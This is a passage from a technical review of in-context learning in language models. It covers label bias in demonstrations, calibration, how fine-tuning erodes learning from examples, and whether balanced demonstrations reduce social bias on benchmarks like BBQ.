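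More examples of the same kind didn't help. With sixteen, Pythia-1B, a small open model, still scored 0%, compared with 65% when the sixteen were balanced across labels. These scores cover only inputs whose correct label was missing from the single-label examples. A model that always answers "cat" gets 0% on dogs but 100% on cats, so its average is 50%, the same as guessing.

This is an extreme form of majority-label bias, a preference for whichever label is most common in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the study, classified 0% of the dog descriptions correctly when all eight labels were "cat" and 42% when seven were.

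The models seemed to treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers. When the demonstrations used a mixture of five nonsense labels, the models gave 42 to 67% of their probability to those labels and less than 0.2% to "dog". The effect was milder in a version with four animals, where leaving "dog" out of the demonstrations lowered its average probability on dog descriptions from 0.33 to 0.04 in Pythia-1B, from 0.56 to 0.35 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.82 to 0.41 in Qwen3-8B. A rare label therefore needs at least one example.

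The models could still tell dogs from cats. In Llama 3.2 1B, the activations in the middle layers indicated the correct animal almost every time, even when all the demonstrations were labeled "cat". Later layers replaced the correct answer with the label from the prompt. Copying attention activations from a balanced prompt into three layers of Pythia-1B restored 98% of the lost probability.

All the main tests used models without instruction tuning. Two tuned models showed the same problem with plain prompts, but the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points in one and reversed it in the other. The paper has no results for models above 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the strongest models of 2026.

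The examples in a short prompt can easily all have the same label by chance. If a dataset has two equally common labels, four randomly chosen examples will all share a label in 1 of 8 draws, and eight examples will in 1 of 128. Choosing the examples most similar to the question makes this more likely, since similar inputs often have the same label.

### One corrective example

In the eight-example experiments, the corrective demonstration mentioned earlier restored full accuracy only when it came last. The paper therefore recommends ending every prompt with a varied, correctly labelled example.

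The evidence doesn't fully support that advice, because the test covered only dog descriptions, and a model that simply repeated the last label would also have scored 100%. The corrective example may have restored the model's ability to tell cats from dogs, or it may have just switched its fixed answer from "cat" to "dog". Accuracy on cat descriptions would show which happened. Until someone reports that result, a balanced set of examples in mixed order is safer.

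### Calibration

Calibration tries to remove a model's general preference for a label by adjusting its output probabilities. A common version, contextual calibration, replaces the question with an empty one such as "N/A", measures the probability of each label, and divides each label's probability on the real question by that baseline.

Suppose that after eight "cat" demonstrations, a model gives "cat" 95% and "dog" 5% when the input is "N/A". For a description of a dog, it gives 85% and 15%. Dividing the second pair by the first gives 0.89 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", so the corrected answer is "dog". Calibration can only help if the description changes the probabilities. If it also produced 95% and 5%, both results would be 1, and calibration could not favor either label.

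Contextual calibration corrected the effect of uniform labels in Pythia-1B on some tasks but not others. It raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on cats and dogs, but accuracy stayed at 0% on a task involving negation. *In-Context Fixation* describes the cats and dogs result as leaving a gap of 40 points, apparently measured from a perfect score. Balanced demonstrations gave this model only 56% in the main comparison of models, so calibration may have recovered most of the lost accuracy on cats and dogs.

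A correction measured for one set of demonstrations may be wrong for another. This matters when a system selects new examples for each question, because the label preference shifts every time. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, estimate the shift from how unexpected each label in the prompt is to the model. They define surprise as

surprise = −log p(label | input, earlier demonstrations).

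If a model gives True a probability of 90%, True has a surprise of 0.1 and False a surprise of 2.3 (using natural logarithms). On four datasets, the more surprising a new demonstration's label was, the further it moved the model's general preference towards that label. Tan and colleagues trained a small network to turn the sequence of surprises into a correction for each question. With three demonstrations per prompt, the method raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 74.1% to 78.7% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and from 77.4% to 81.0% for one with 7 billion. Contextual calibration, repeated for each question, lowered the smaller model's average by 1.3 points and raised the larger one's by 0.8.

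The method needs labelled examples to train the extra network. It also makes only one adjustment per label, which matters more for a fine-tuned bias because it leaves the method with the same weakness against shortcuts that Matton and colleagues found in standard calibration. Calibration can correct a side effect of the demonstrations, but the demonstrations still have to offset the shortcut.

### Order and position

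Recency bias, the preference for labels near the end of the prompt, isn't universal. Tan and colleagues found that their models' predictions tended to shift away from the most recent labels. Ending the prompt with a particular label to push the model toward it could therefore have the opposite effect.

Models can also lean towards the rule that the last few examples share. Kossen and colleagues gave models a run of normal labels followed by an equal number of flipped ones, or the reverse, and the models leaned towards whichever kind came last. By the same logic, a feature-balanced set could lose some of its balancing effect if its last four examples all fit the length rule, so it is worth spreading the combinations of label and length through the prompt as well as counting them.

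Strictly alternating the labels is a poor way to do this. *In-Context Fixation* reports in an appendix that when the labels ran cat, dog, cat, dog through all eight demonstrations, accuracy in Pythia models with at least a billion weights was 72 to 81 points lower than with shuffled labels. A model that continues the pattern will answer "cat" next, whatever the description. Reshuffling the examples for each question avoids this and keeps any one order from affecting every answer.

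The position of the whole block of demonstrations also matters. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same five demonstrations between the start and end of the system prompt (the general instructions that come before a conversation) and the start and end of the user's message. They tested ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on eight tasks. The start of the system prompt usually worked best, with gains of up to 6 points. Putting the demonstrations after the question changed more than 30% of the answers on question-answering tasks without making them more accurate.

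There were exceptions, especially among large models. Llama 3 70B did much better on arithmetic problems when the demonstrations came after the question, and the best position for news topics differed between the 3-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. None of these tests involved a planted bias. The start of the system prompt is a reasonable first choice for corrective demonstrations, but anyone relying on them should compare positions on the model they plan to deploy, using examples that conflict with its prior.

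## Fine-tuning that weakens a model's ability to learn from examples

Examples in the prompt can correct a bias only if the model still learns from them, and fine-tuning can weaken that ability. Training that teaches a model a false rule may therefore also make the rule harder to correct with examples.

### A network simple enough to solve exactly

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, worked out how this damage can arise in a very small network. The network predicts a number y from d input numbers, x. Each task has its own list of d weights, called the task vector θ, and the right answer is the weighted sum of the inputs plus some random noise:

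y = θ·x + noise.

A prompt contains n example inputs with their answers, followed by a question without an answer. Since θ differs from task to task, the network has to infer it from the examples.

The network is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the attention in ordinary language models. Its query-key matrix determines how much weight each example gets for a given question, and its value matrix determines what each example contributes to the answer. If the inputs are independent and have a variance of 1, pretraining on many random tasks with long prompts leads to the prediction

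ŷ = (1/(n+1)) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

Each example's answer yᵢ counts in proportion to how well its inputs xᵢ match the question's inputs x. With only one input and the rule y = 2x, each example contributes about 2xᵢ² times x. Because xᵢ² averages 1, the prediction approaches 2x as the number of examples grows. Without examples, the network predicts zero for every question, which is the best guess when positive and negative weights are equally likely.

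Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on a single task, θ₀, with no examples in the prompt, so it had to store θ₀ in its weights. They tested it on θ₀ and on the opposite task, −θ₀, where every answer changes sign. The opposite task represents a correction that reverses the learned rule. Like flipped labels, it is a harder test than correcting a length bias.

### Four ways of training

The test error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true answer. Noise adds an unavoidable σ² to this error. A network that always predicts zero has an error of σ² + |θ₀|², where |θ₀|² is the sum of the squared task weights. (For correlated inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the second term becomes θ₀ᵀΣθ₀.) The table gives the error above σ² as a multiple of |θ₀|², using d = 16 where the result depends on d.

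| What was trained | Trained task, no examples | Opposite task, no examples | Trained task, unlimited examples | Opposite task, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All attention weights, on prompts without examples | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only, on prompts without examples | 2/(d+4) = 0.1 | (4d+10)/(d+4) = 3.7 | 1/(d+4)² = 1/400 | 1/(d+4)² = 1/400 |
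| Value matrix only, on prompts with and without examples | 2/(d+4) = 0.1 | (4d+10)/(d+4) = 3.7 | 0 | 4/(d+4)² = 1/100 |

Lee and colleagues give all these formulas except the one that yields 3.7, which follows from their solution for the value matrix.

Fine-tuning all the attention weights gives a perfect score on the trained task without examples, but with unlimited examples, the error on both tasks is as large as if the network always predicted zero. Training only the value matrix slightly reduces accuracy without examples, but the error with unlimited examples is smaller by a factor of (d+4)². Both methods produce a strongly biased network, with an error of 4 or 3.7 on the opposite task when the prompt has no examples, but examples can correct the bias only if just the value matrix was trained.

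### Erasing the bias and the skill together

The fully fine-tuned network doesn't just have the same error as one that always predicts zero. With enough examples, its prediction really does approach zero, as one can see by putting the fine-tuned weights into the attention formula:

ŷ = [θ₀·x + Σ(θ₀·xᵢ + yᵢ/w)] / (n+1).

Here w is a positive number that training without examples does not determine. With no examples, the formula reduces to θ₀·x, the rule the network learned. Fine-tuning has set the part of the query-key matrix that compares examples with the question to zero, so the weight on each example no longer depends on how well it matches the question. With n examples, their positive and negative contributions average out to zero, and the one term that depends on the question, the learned rule, shrinks to 1/(n+1) of its original size, or 1/21 with twenty examples.

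The examples therefore remove the skill along with the bias. On the opposite task, the error above σ² falls from 4 to 1, a 75% reduction, but on the trained task it rises from 0 to 1. Someone who tested only the opposite task would conclude that the correction had mostly worked.

The error can be even higher with a finite number of examples than in the limit. Lee and colleagues used five inputs, |θ₀|² = 1 and σ² = 0.1 in their experiments, and the fully fine-tuned network behaved as the formula predicts for w = 0.52. With those values and twenty examples, the error above σ² is 1.31 on the trained task and 1.15 on the opposite one, so always predicting zero would give a lower error on both.

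The same formulas apply to a correction that keeps part of the learned rule, which is closer to the case of a length bias. Suppose two of sixteen inputs represent meaning and length, and fine-tuning gave each a weight of 1. The corrected rule gives meaning a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. Without examples, the fully fine-tuned network's error exceeds σ² by 1 because it still gives length a weight of 1. With unlimited examples, the excess is still 1 because the network now gives both inputs a weight of 0. If fine-tuning changed only the value matrix, the excess also starts at 1, but examples reduce it to 0.005.

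Training only the value matrix works better because the network still weights examples by how well they match the question. With unlimited examples, its prediction approaches

ŷ = (θ + θ₀/(d+4))·x,

where θ is the task in the prompt. For d = 16, this is the right answer plus one twentieth of the old rule, and squaring one twentieth gives the 1/400 in the table.

The last row of the table shows the effect of adding a few-shot loss, which also trains the network on θ₀ with examples in the prompt. This reduces the weight on the examples' answers to 19/20. On the trained task, the 1/20 missing from the examples' weight and the 1/20 left over from the old rule cancel exactly. On the opposite task, they add up to 1/10, so the error is 1/100. Training with examples of the biased task therefore makes the network slightly worse at using examples that contradict that task.

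### How far to trust a linear model

Real language models have many layers, and their attention isn't linear. The theory also describes a network trained until it reaches the best possible score, whereas developers usually stop much earlier. The results for unlimited examples are a poor guide to short prompts. With sixteen inputs and no noise, even the pretrained network does worse than predicting zero if it gets between one and fourteen examples.

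Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested it with no examples in the prompt and with seven. The table shows accuracy in percent. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Matrices trained | Humanities, no examples | Humanities, seven examples | STEM, no examples | STEM, seven examples |
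|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Value only | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | 69.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |

Before fine-tuning, seven examples raised accuracy on the humanities questions by 6.5 points. After fine-tuning, they lowered it by 3.2 points when all three matrices had changed and by 2.5 when only the value matrix had. Restricting training to the value matrix therefore helped only a little on these questions. It made a clearer difference on STEM questions, where it left accuracy with seven examples almost unchanged. As in the theory, the few-shot loss helped slightly on the trained subject and did harm on others.

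The test set had 1,000 questions across four subject groups. If the groups were equal in size, the advantage of value-only training on the humanities questions with seven examples is about four questions. Training only the query matrix or only the key matrix reduced seven-example accuracy on those questions less than training only the value matrix did, which the theory doesn't predict. But those two methods improved accuracy without examples by less than half as much, so they may have changed the model less.

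In another of their tests, the model had to say which of four ranges a question's word count fell into. Without examples, the original model got 26.7% right, close to guessing. With seven examples, the model with all three matrices fine-tuned got 46.6% right and the value-only model got 47.8%. Both fine-tuned models could therefore still learn a rule based on length from examples in the prompt. Lee and colleagues call their MMLU results "illustrative rather than conclusive".

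### Losses in larger models

Examples can also become less useful when they agree with what a model has learned. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) invented 75 news items, including one that defines "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on them. As the models got better at answering questions about the news from memory, they often got worse at answering the same questions with the news in the prompt. Park and colleagues call this the "curse of overexposure".

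The drop can't come from a conflict between the prompt and the training, because both contained the same facts. In this respect it resembles the linear network's loss on its own trained task. But the drop appeared in most training runs, not all, and longer training often restored the lost accuracy, which the linear theory doesn't predict. Another difference is that the prompts contained facts instead of labelled demonstrations, and a model may process the two differently.

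He and Hu (2026) tested demonstrations more closely in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*. They gave Llama 2 7B two-class tasks and assigned the labels A and B to the classes at random, so the model could learn what the labels meant only from the demonstrations. It was right 66.9% of the time after correct demonstrations and 36.3% of the time after demonstrations with the labels swapped. The gap of 30.6 points measures how much its answers depended on the labels in the prompt.

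He and Hu then fine-tuned the model for 5,000 steps on a mixture of instructions. When they trained all the weights, the gap fell to 18.8 points. It stayed at 30.2 points when they froze the attention weights, and at 27.5 when they trained attention but froze the other main part of each layer. Changing attention alone therefore did little harm here, whereas in the linear network it caused all the harm. The size of the loss is uncertain because most of the results come from a single training run and the confidence intervals for the original and fully fine-tuned models overlap slightly.

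This loss may barely show in a model's attention patterns. He and Hu measured how much the attention pattern changed when they swapped correct demonstrations for mislabelled ones, on a scale from 0 to about 1.414. The original model scored 0.516, and the model with all its weights fine-tuned scored 0.500, even though the fine-tuned model's answers depended much less on the demonstrations.

They also trained a model to make this attention score as high as possible. The score reached 1.413, but the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 37.1% early in training to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The token with the most attention was a label 58% of the time in the original model, but only 26% of the time after this training. Much of the attention had moved to punctuation, formatting and the text of the demonstrations.

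On a separate question-answering test, this model performed almost equally well with correct and incorrect demonstrations. He and Hu take this as evidence that a model can attend to examples without using them. But the gap was also close to zero in the three models trained without the attention target, which weakens that evidence. On the test with random labels, the model trained for high attention scores had the largest gap, at 35.2 points. Still, the results give little reason to trust attention scores instead of checking whether a model's answers change when the demonstrations do.

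### Putting demonstrations in the training prompts

If training on isolated questions weakens a model's use of examples, one remedy is to include examples in the training prompts. Symbol tuning does this across many tasks with arbitrary labels. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) did it for one task at a time in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. On 23 difficult tasks, they compared three ways of using the same labelled examples: putting them in an unchanged model's prompt, training on each one separately, or training on prompts in which each question follows several other examples. Models trained the third way were also given examples in the prompt when tested. The table shows average accuracy for Gemma 2 models, with about 150 examples available for most tasks.

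| Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning with demonstrations | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

The combined method did best at every model size, and with it the 2-billion-weight model did better than the 27-billion-weight model with demonstrations alone. Most of the benefit came from the first demonstration in each training prompt, and the gains levelled off at around five demonstrations. Using LoRA instead of training all the weights made almost no difference to the combined method's results.

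Bornschein and colleagues also flipped the labels on a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, so the right answer was No when it did and Yes when it didn't. The 27-billion-parameter model did badly when it had only demonstrations to learn from. Both kinds of fine-tuning did much better, especially the kind with demonstrations, and stating in the prompt that the answers were reversed improved both further. But the training labels were flipped too, so the test measured how well training can overcome a prior from pretraining. Testing whether examples can correct a planted bias would require training the model on one rule and putting examples of another in the prompt.

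High accuracy on the trained task doesn't show that a model can still learn from examples in its prompt. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying how similar the examples were to the question, mainly in translation from English. When the prompt contained a very similar example, models fine-tuned on isolated sentences translated worse than the original models did. Surprisingly, models trained with random examples in their prompts did even worse. Those examples had rarely helped with the sentence being translated, so the models learned to rely on their weights, and a useful example made little difference to their accuracy.

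Training with only the most similar examples caused a different problem. These models did well when the prompt contained a close match but were weaker without one, and they sometimes copied an irrelevant answer. Asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials into Lithuanian, one of them copied the Lithuanian translation of "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", the first example in its prompt.

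Malu and colleagues got the best results by mixing random and similar examples in training. They gave half the training questions random examples, a quarter the most similar examples available, and the remaining quarter one similar example among random ones. In about a tenth of the prompts of the first two kinds, they also replaced one example with a paraphrase of the question, paired with the correct answer. Models trained this way could use a relevant example, ignore irrelevant ones, and still do the task when nothing in the prompt helped.

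This makes the results from Bornschein and colleagues harder to interpret, because they also chose their training demonstrations at random. But they trained on at most about 150 examples per task, compared with 50,000 for Malu and colleagues, so their models may have had less time to learn to ignore the prompt. Malu and colleagues also didn't test classification, where a demonstration can be useful without closely resembling the question.

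Demonstrations in the training prompts could also affect how strongly a model learns a bias. When Park and colleagues placed the news before related questions and answers in the training text, the models learned almost nothing they could later use without the news. The answers were already easy to predict from the prompt, which left little error for training to correct. Likewise, if the demonstrations in a training prompt all follow the length rule, a model might infer the rule from the prompt each time and store less of it in its weights. Balanced demonstrations could then correct the model easily. But demonstrations drawn from the same biased data could instead reinforce the rule, as the few-shot loss does in the linear network.

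### Why the length bias was still correctable

In the length-bias experiments, sixteen demonstrations still had a strong effect after fine-tuning, most clearly when opposite demonstrations reversed the bias. The fully fine-tuned linear network could never do this, because it doesn't connect the examples' answers to their inputs. The random demonstrations are weaker evidence, because a model that had lost both the bias and the ability to learn from examples would also show no trend across lengths.

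The training may have been too light to do much damage. Schoch and Ji used LoRA and only 200 examples, and in the small networks that Arora and colleagues trained, early fine-tuning changed the prior but little else. The small number of examples seems a better explanation than LoRA, because Malu and colleagues also used LoRA, with a rank of only 16, and still found that fine-tuning made models worse at using a closely related example. Lee and colleagues found a loss of a few points after five passes over 1,000 examples, although their adapters had a rank of 128.

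Length may also be an unusually easy rule to learn from a prompt, as the word-count test suggests. If so, an equally damaged model might still respond to examples about length but not to those that depend on meaning. Large models may also have many ways of using examples, and fine-tuning on a narrow task may leave most of them intact.

An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same length bias with different amounts of training. QNLI, the largest dataset that Schoch and Ji used, has 105,000 training examples, enough to compare training sets of 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Drawing every set from the longest quarter of one label's examples and the shortest quarter of the other's would keep the difference in length about the same. For each size, researchers would train one model with LoRA on the value matrices, another with LoRA on all the attention matrices, and a third by changing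 all its weights.

They would then give every model feature-balanced sets of 16, 32, 64 and 128 demonstrations and measure accuracy separately on prior-conflicting examples and the rest. They would also run He and Hu's test with random labels, which measures the use of demonstrations independently of the length bias. If heavier training only strengthens the prior, larger sets should eventually restore accuracy on the prior-conflicting examples, and the random-label results should hardly change. If it damages in-context learning, the random-label gap should shrink, and accuracy should level off too low even with more demonstrations. Comparing models whose biases were equally strong before the correction would show whether the choice of weights to train matters as much as the linear theory predicts.

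## Balanced examples and social bias

Researchers planted the length bias and most of the triggers described so far, so they knew which rule the model had learned and could compare the model with one that had never learned it. They usually don't know in advance which stereotypes about people a model has learned, or whether it learned them in pretraining, later tuning or both, and they rarely have an unbiased copy for comparison. They rely instead on test questions written to reveal the bias.

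### The BBQ benchmark

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions built from 325 handwritten templates. The questions cover stereotypes about age, disability, gender, nationality, appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation. Each template has an ambiguous version, whose text doesn't contain the answer, and a clear version, which adds it.

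An invented item with this design reads, "A 24-year-old and a 70-year-old were both using the library's new self-service machine. Who needed help with it?" The options are the 24-year-old, the 70-year-old and "cannot be determined".

| Version | Added text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | None | Cannot be determined |
| Clear, against the stereotype | "The 24-year-old couldn't scan a single book, but the 70-year-old finished in a minute." | The 24-year-old |
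| Clear, fitting the stereotype | The same sentence with the ages swapped | The 70-year-old |

The middle row is a prior-conflicting example for a model that associates old age with trouble using technology. BBQ also includes a reversed version of each question ("Who managed without help?"). A model that names the 70-year-old in both cases tends to name older people whatever the question, rather than applying a stereotype about what they can do.

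Accuracy is measured separately on ambiguous and clear items. The bias score for clear items is

s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers other than "unknown") − 1.

A perfect model scores 0, because the correct answer fits the stereotype on half of the clear items. For ambiguous items, Parrish and colleagues calculate s the same way and multiply it by (1 − accuracy), so a model that guesses more often scores higher. Both scores run from −100% to 100%.

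Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous items with 60 "unknowns", 30 guesses that fit the stereotype and 10 that go against it. Its accuracy is 60%, s is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5, and the bias score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which equals (30 − 10)/100. A model can therefore lower its bias score by guessing less often, even if its remaining guesses are as stereotyped as before.

The models that Parrish and colleagues tested got at most 67.5% of the ambiguous items right, and up to 77% of their errors fitted the stereotype. On clear items, they were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer fitted the stereotype. The researchers warn that a bias score near zero doesn't prove a model is unbiased, because each category has only a few dozen templates, all about stereotypes common in the United States.

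### Eight examples on GPT-3

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, tested balanced examples on code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model. Their balanced set had eight examples, which included both ambiguous and clear questions and answers both for and against stereotypes. Three other sets contained only ambiguous questions. In one, every answer was "unknown", which is correct. In another, every answer was a guess that fit the stereotype, and in the third, every answer was a guess that went against it.

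The table gives the results in percent. The last column follows from the accuracy and bias score on ambiguous items, assuming that every answer was one of the three options.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias score, ambiguous | Bias score, clear | Guesses on ambiguous items that fit the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 | about 55 |
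| Balanced | 96.8 | 76.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | about 88 |
| All "unknown" | 99.9 | 13.2 | 0.0 | −3.5 | too few to say |
| All stereotyped | 2.6 | 97.3 | 24.7 | 3.2 | about 63 |
| All against the stereotype | 2.5 | 97.0 | 23.6 | 3.1 | about 62 |

The balanced set gave by far the best combination of accuracies. But the bias score on ambiguous items was already low and fell only from 3.7 to 2.4. The model guessed on 3.2% of these items, down from 39.5%, but the few guesses it made fitted the stereotype more often than before. With the examples, the model apparently got better at judging when to guess, but its guesses didn't become fairer. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from learning the question format, since the zero-shot model got fewer than half of the clear items right.

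The last row is the most surprising because eight answers against the stereotype left the model almost as biased as eight answers in favour of it, whereas opposite demonstrations had reversed the length bias. Si and colleagues take both rows as evidence that the model picks up whatever bias the examples contain, but that doesn't explain why examples that contradicted the stereotype produced stereotyped answers. A simpler explanation is that both sets taught the model never to answer "unknown", and its prior then determined whom it named.

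It may be hard for a model to learn "go against the stereotype" from eight examples because it would have to identify the stereotyped answer each time. Examples that all went against the same stereotype did reverse the bias. Si and colleagues also tested the model on WinoBias, where each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and asked whom the pronoun referred to. The next table shows accuracy on the harder sentences, where grammar alone doesn't determine the answer.

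| Sixteen demonstrations | Answer fits the gender stereotype | Answer goes against it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.2% | 81.1% | 8.1 |
| All fitting the stereotype | 93.4% | 42.4% | 51.0 |
| All against the stereotype | 50.8% | 80.8% | −30.0 |

The opposite set was no better than the balanced one on sentences that go against the stereotype, and it was much worse on sentences that follow it. The balanced set left a gap of 8.1 points, which was larger when one kind of example came last. The comparison doesn't include zero-shot answers, so it doesn't show how much of the original bias the balanced examples offset.

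### Answering "unknown" too often

The eight "unknown" examples produced a perfect bias score on ambiguous items and 13.2% accuracy on clear ones. As *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) points out, a model that always refused to choose would appear unbiased even if it wasn't. The Mistral-7B model described near the start of this report had the same problem.

Instructions can have this effect even when the examples favor stereotyped answers. Si and colleagues took the prompt with eight stereotyped answers and added an instruction to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" when information was insufficient. Accuracy on ambiguous items rose from 2.6% to 96.6%, but accuracy on clear items fell from 97.3% to 51.5%.

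Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, found a similar trade-off in newer models. They tested three ways of prompting a model to be fair, none of which used balanced demonstrations. Prefix Prompting adds an instruction or a role, such as that of a fair-minded person. Self-Debiasing asks the model to explain which answers rely on invalid assumptions before answering. DDP builds its prompts from a causal account of how training data link social groups to outcomes. They compared these with their own method, BBA, which leaves the prompt unchanged and fixes the activations of selected neurons just before the model's output. The table shows average accuracy in percent on BBQ questions about gender, nationality and religion.

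| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, ambiguous | Llama 3.1 8B, clear | Llama 3.2 3B, ambiguous | Llama 3.2 3B, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 91.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 |
| Prefix Prompting | 75.1 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 69.0 |
| Self-Debiasing | 87.7 | 73.0 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| DDP | 56.9 | 89.9 | 60.4 | 83.4 |
| BBA | 74.5 | 89.0 | 68.1 | 80.0 |

With the larger model, Self-Debiasing raised accuracy by 33 points on ambiguous questions and lowered it by 18 on clear ones. Overall accuracy still improved because half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. With these figures, overall accuracy would fall if fewer than about 35% of questions were ambiguous, as seems likely in ordinary use. Someone might accept that loss if a stereotyped answer does more harm than an unnecessary "unknown".

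The size of the trade-off depends on the method. On Llama 3.1 8B, BBA did about as well as Prefix Prompting on ambiguous items and lost less than half as much accuracy on clear ones. It also depends on the subject. Self-Debiasing raised the same model's average accuracy on questions about nationality from 65.0% to 87.7%, but lowered it on questions about gender from 76.9% to 72.6%.

Models also sometimes choose "unknown" for questions they could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions where they had chosen that option, this time without offering it. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests they could answer about a third of the questions, assuming they guessed on the rest. Yet when the models were asked why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of their responses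 described the question as unanswerable.

Balanced demonstrations have an advantage over a general instruction to be fair because their clear examples show the model when to commit to an answer. In the GPT-3 experiment, however, the model answered 76.0% of clear items correctly with the balanced prompt, compared with about 97% with the prompts that discouraged "unknown". Most of its errors on clear items were therefore probably unnecessary "unknown" answers. Adding clear examples might have reduced these errors but also lowered accuracy on the ambiguous items.

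### Predictions about people

Many decisions about people don't allow "unknown" as an answer. A lender, for example, has to approve an application or reject it. Researchers often judge a model's predictions in such cases by demographic parity, which requires the model to predict the favourable outcome at the same rate for each group. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates.

Equalised odds requires the model to predict the favourable outcome at the same rate for each group, both among people who really have that outcome and among people who don't. The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the two differences in rate between groups.

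The two measures can conflict. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women earn more than $50,000. A model that predicts everyone's income correctly has an equalised-odds gap of zero but a parity gap of 0.20.

Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, had GPT-3.5-turbo predict from a person's recorded details whether they earned more than $50,000. They chose the examples in the prompt by gender and income and averaged the results over five random selections.

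| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.223 | 0.320 |
| Half women, half low-income | 0.731 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| All women, half low-income | 0.733 | 0.158 | 0.186 |
| All women, all low-income | 0.723 | 0.156 | 0.191 |

Most of the benefit came from having demonstrations at all. The balanced set achieved 80% of the largest reduction in the parity gap, and the equalised-odds gap hardly differed between the three sets. Hu and colleagues still recommend favouring the minority group, which in these data is women.

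Every example in the bottom row is a woman with a low income, yet the parity gap was the smallest of the four. This is hard to explain by prior and evidence, because a model that treated the examples as evidence about women should have become more biased against them. The single label also didn't dominate the answers, unlike in the cat and dog experiments. The model identified 61% of the high earners, up from 45% with no examples.

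The gender given in the examples did matter, though. Hu and colleagues took one all-female set with balanced incomes and changed every "female" to "male" and nothing else, which widened the parity gap from 0.145 to 0.227. Changing an all-male set to female narrowed the gap from 0.203 to 0.168. Perhaps examples about women help the model judge women by their jobs and education, whatever the labels, but these figures come from a single random selection of examples.

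Results on text are less encouraging. In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023) tested twelve models on predicting occupations from biographies, classifying the sentiment of tweets and detecting toxic posts. They scored fairness as 100 minus the largest difference in recall between groups, where recall is the share of a label's true cases that the model finds. Adding ten randomly chosen demonstrations improved the models' performance about 70% of the time but made them less fair about 60% of the time.

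Drawing the examples equally from each group helped a little compared with choosing them at random, but on toxic posts and biographies the average fairness score was highest with no examples. On toxic posts, it was 86.6 with no examples, 78.9 with random ones and 82.2 with equal numbers from each group. On biographies, the scores were 94.8, 88.2 and 89.6. On tweets, all three were about 97. The effect varied by model. On toxic posts, the group-balanced examples raised the score of Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, from 71.0 to 82.6, but lowered that of GPT-3.5-turbo from 85.6 to 78.6.

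Some high fairness scores only reflect poor performance. One model got a perfect fairness score of 100 on toxic posts while classifying them slightly worse than random guessing. But GPT-3.5-turbo performed reasonably well without examples and became less fair when examples were added to the prompt.

Aguirre and colleagues balanced the groups but not the labels within each group, so their sets weren't feature-balanced. Ten biographies were too few to balance eight occupations. Five women and five men drawn at random might include two female teachers and no male ones, which would repeat the stereotype. The study therefore shows that equal numbers from each group aren't enough, but it doesn't test the stricter balance that worked against length bias.

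### Reasoning models

*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) used BBQ to compare three models that reason before answering with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size. In all three pairs, the reasoning model did worse on ambiguous items and better on clear ones. At 32 billion weights, the reasoning model's accuracy was 91.7% on ambiguous items and 95.4% on clear ones, while the instruction-tuned model's was 98.7% and 89.7%. The models in each pair also differed in their training, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

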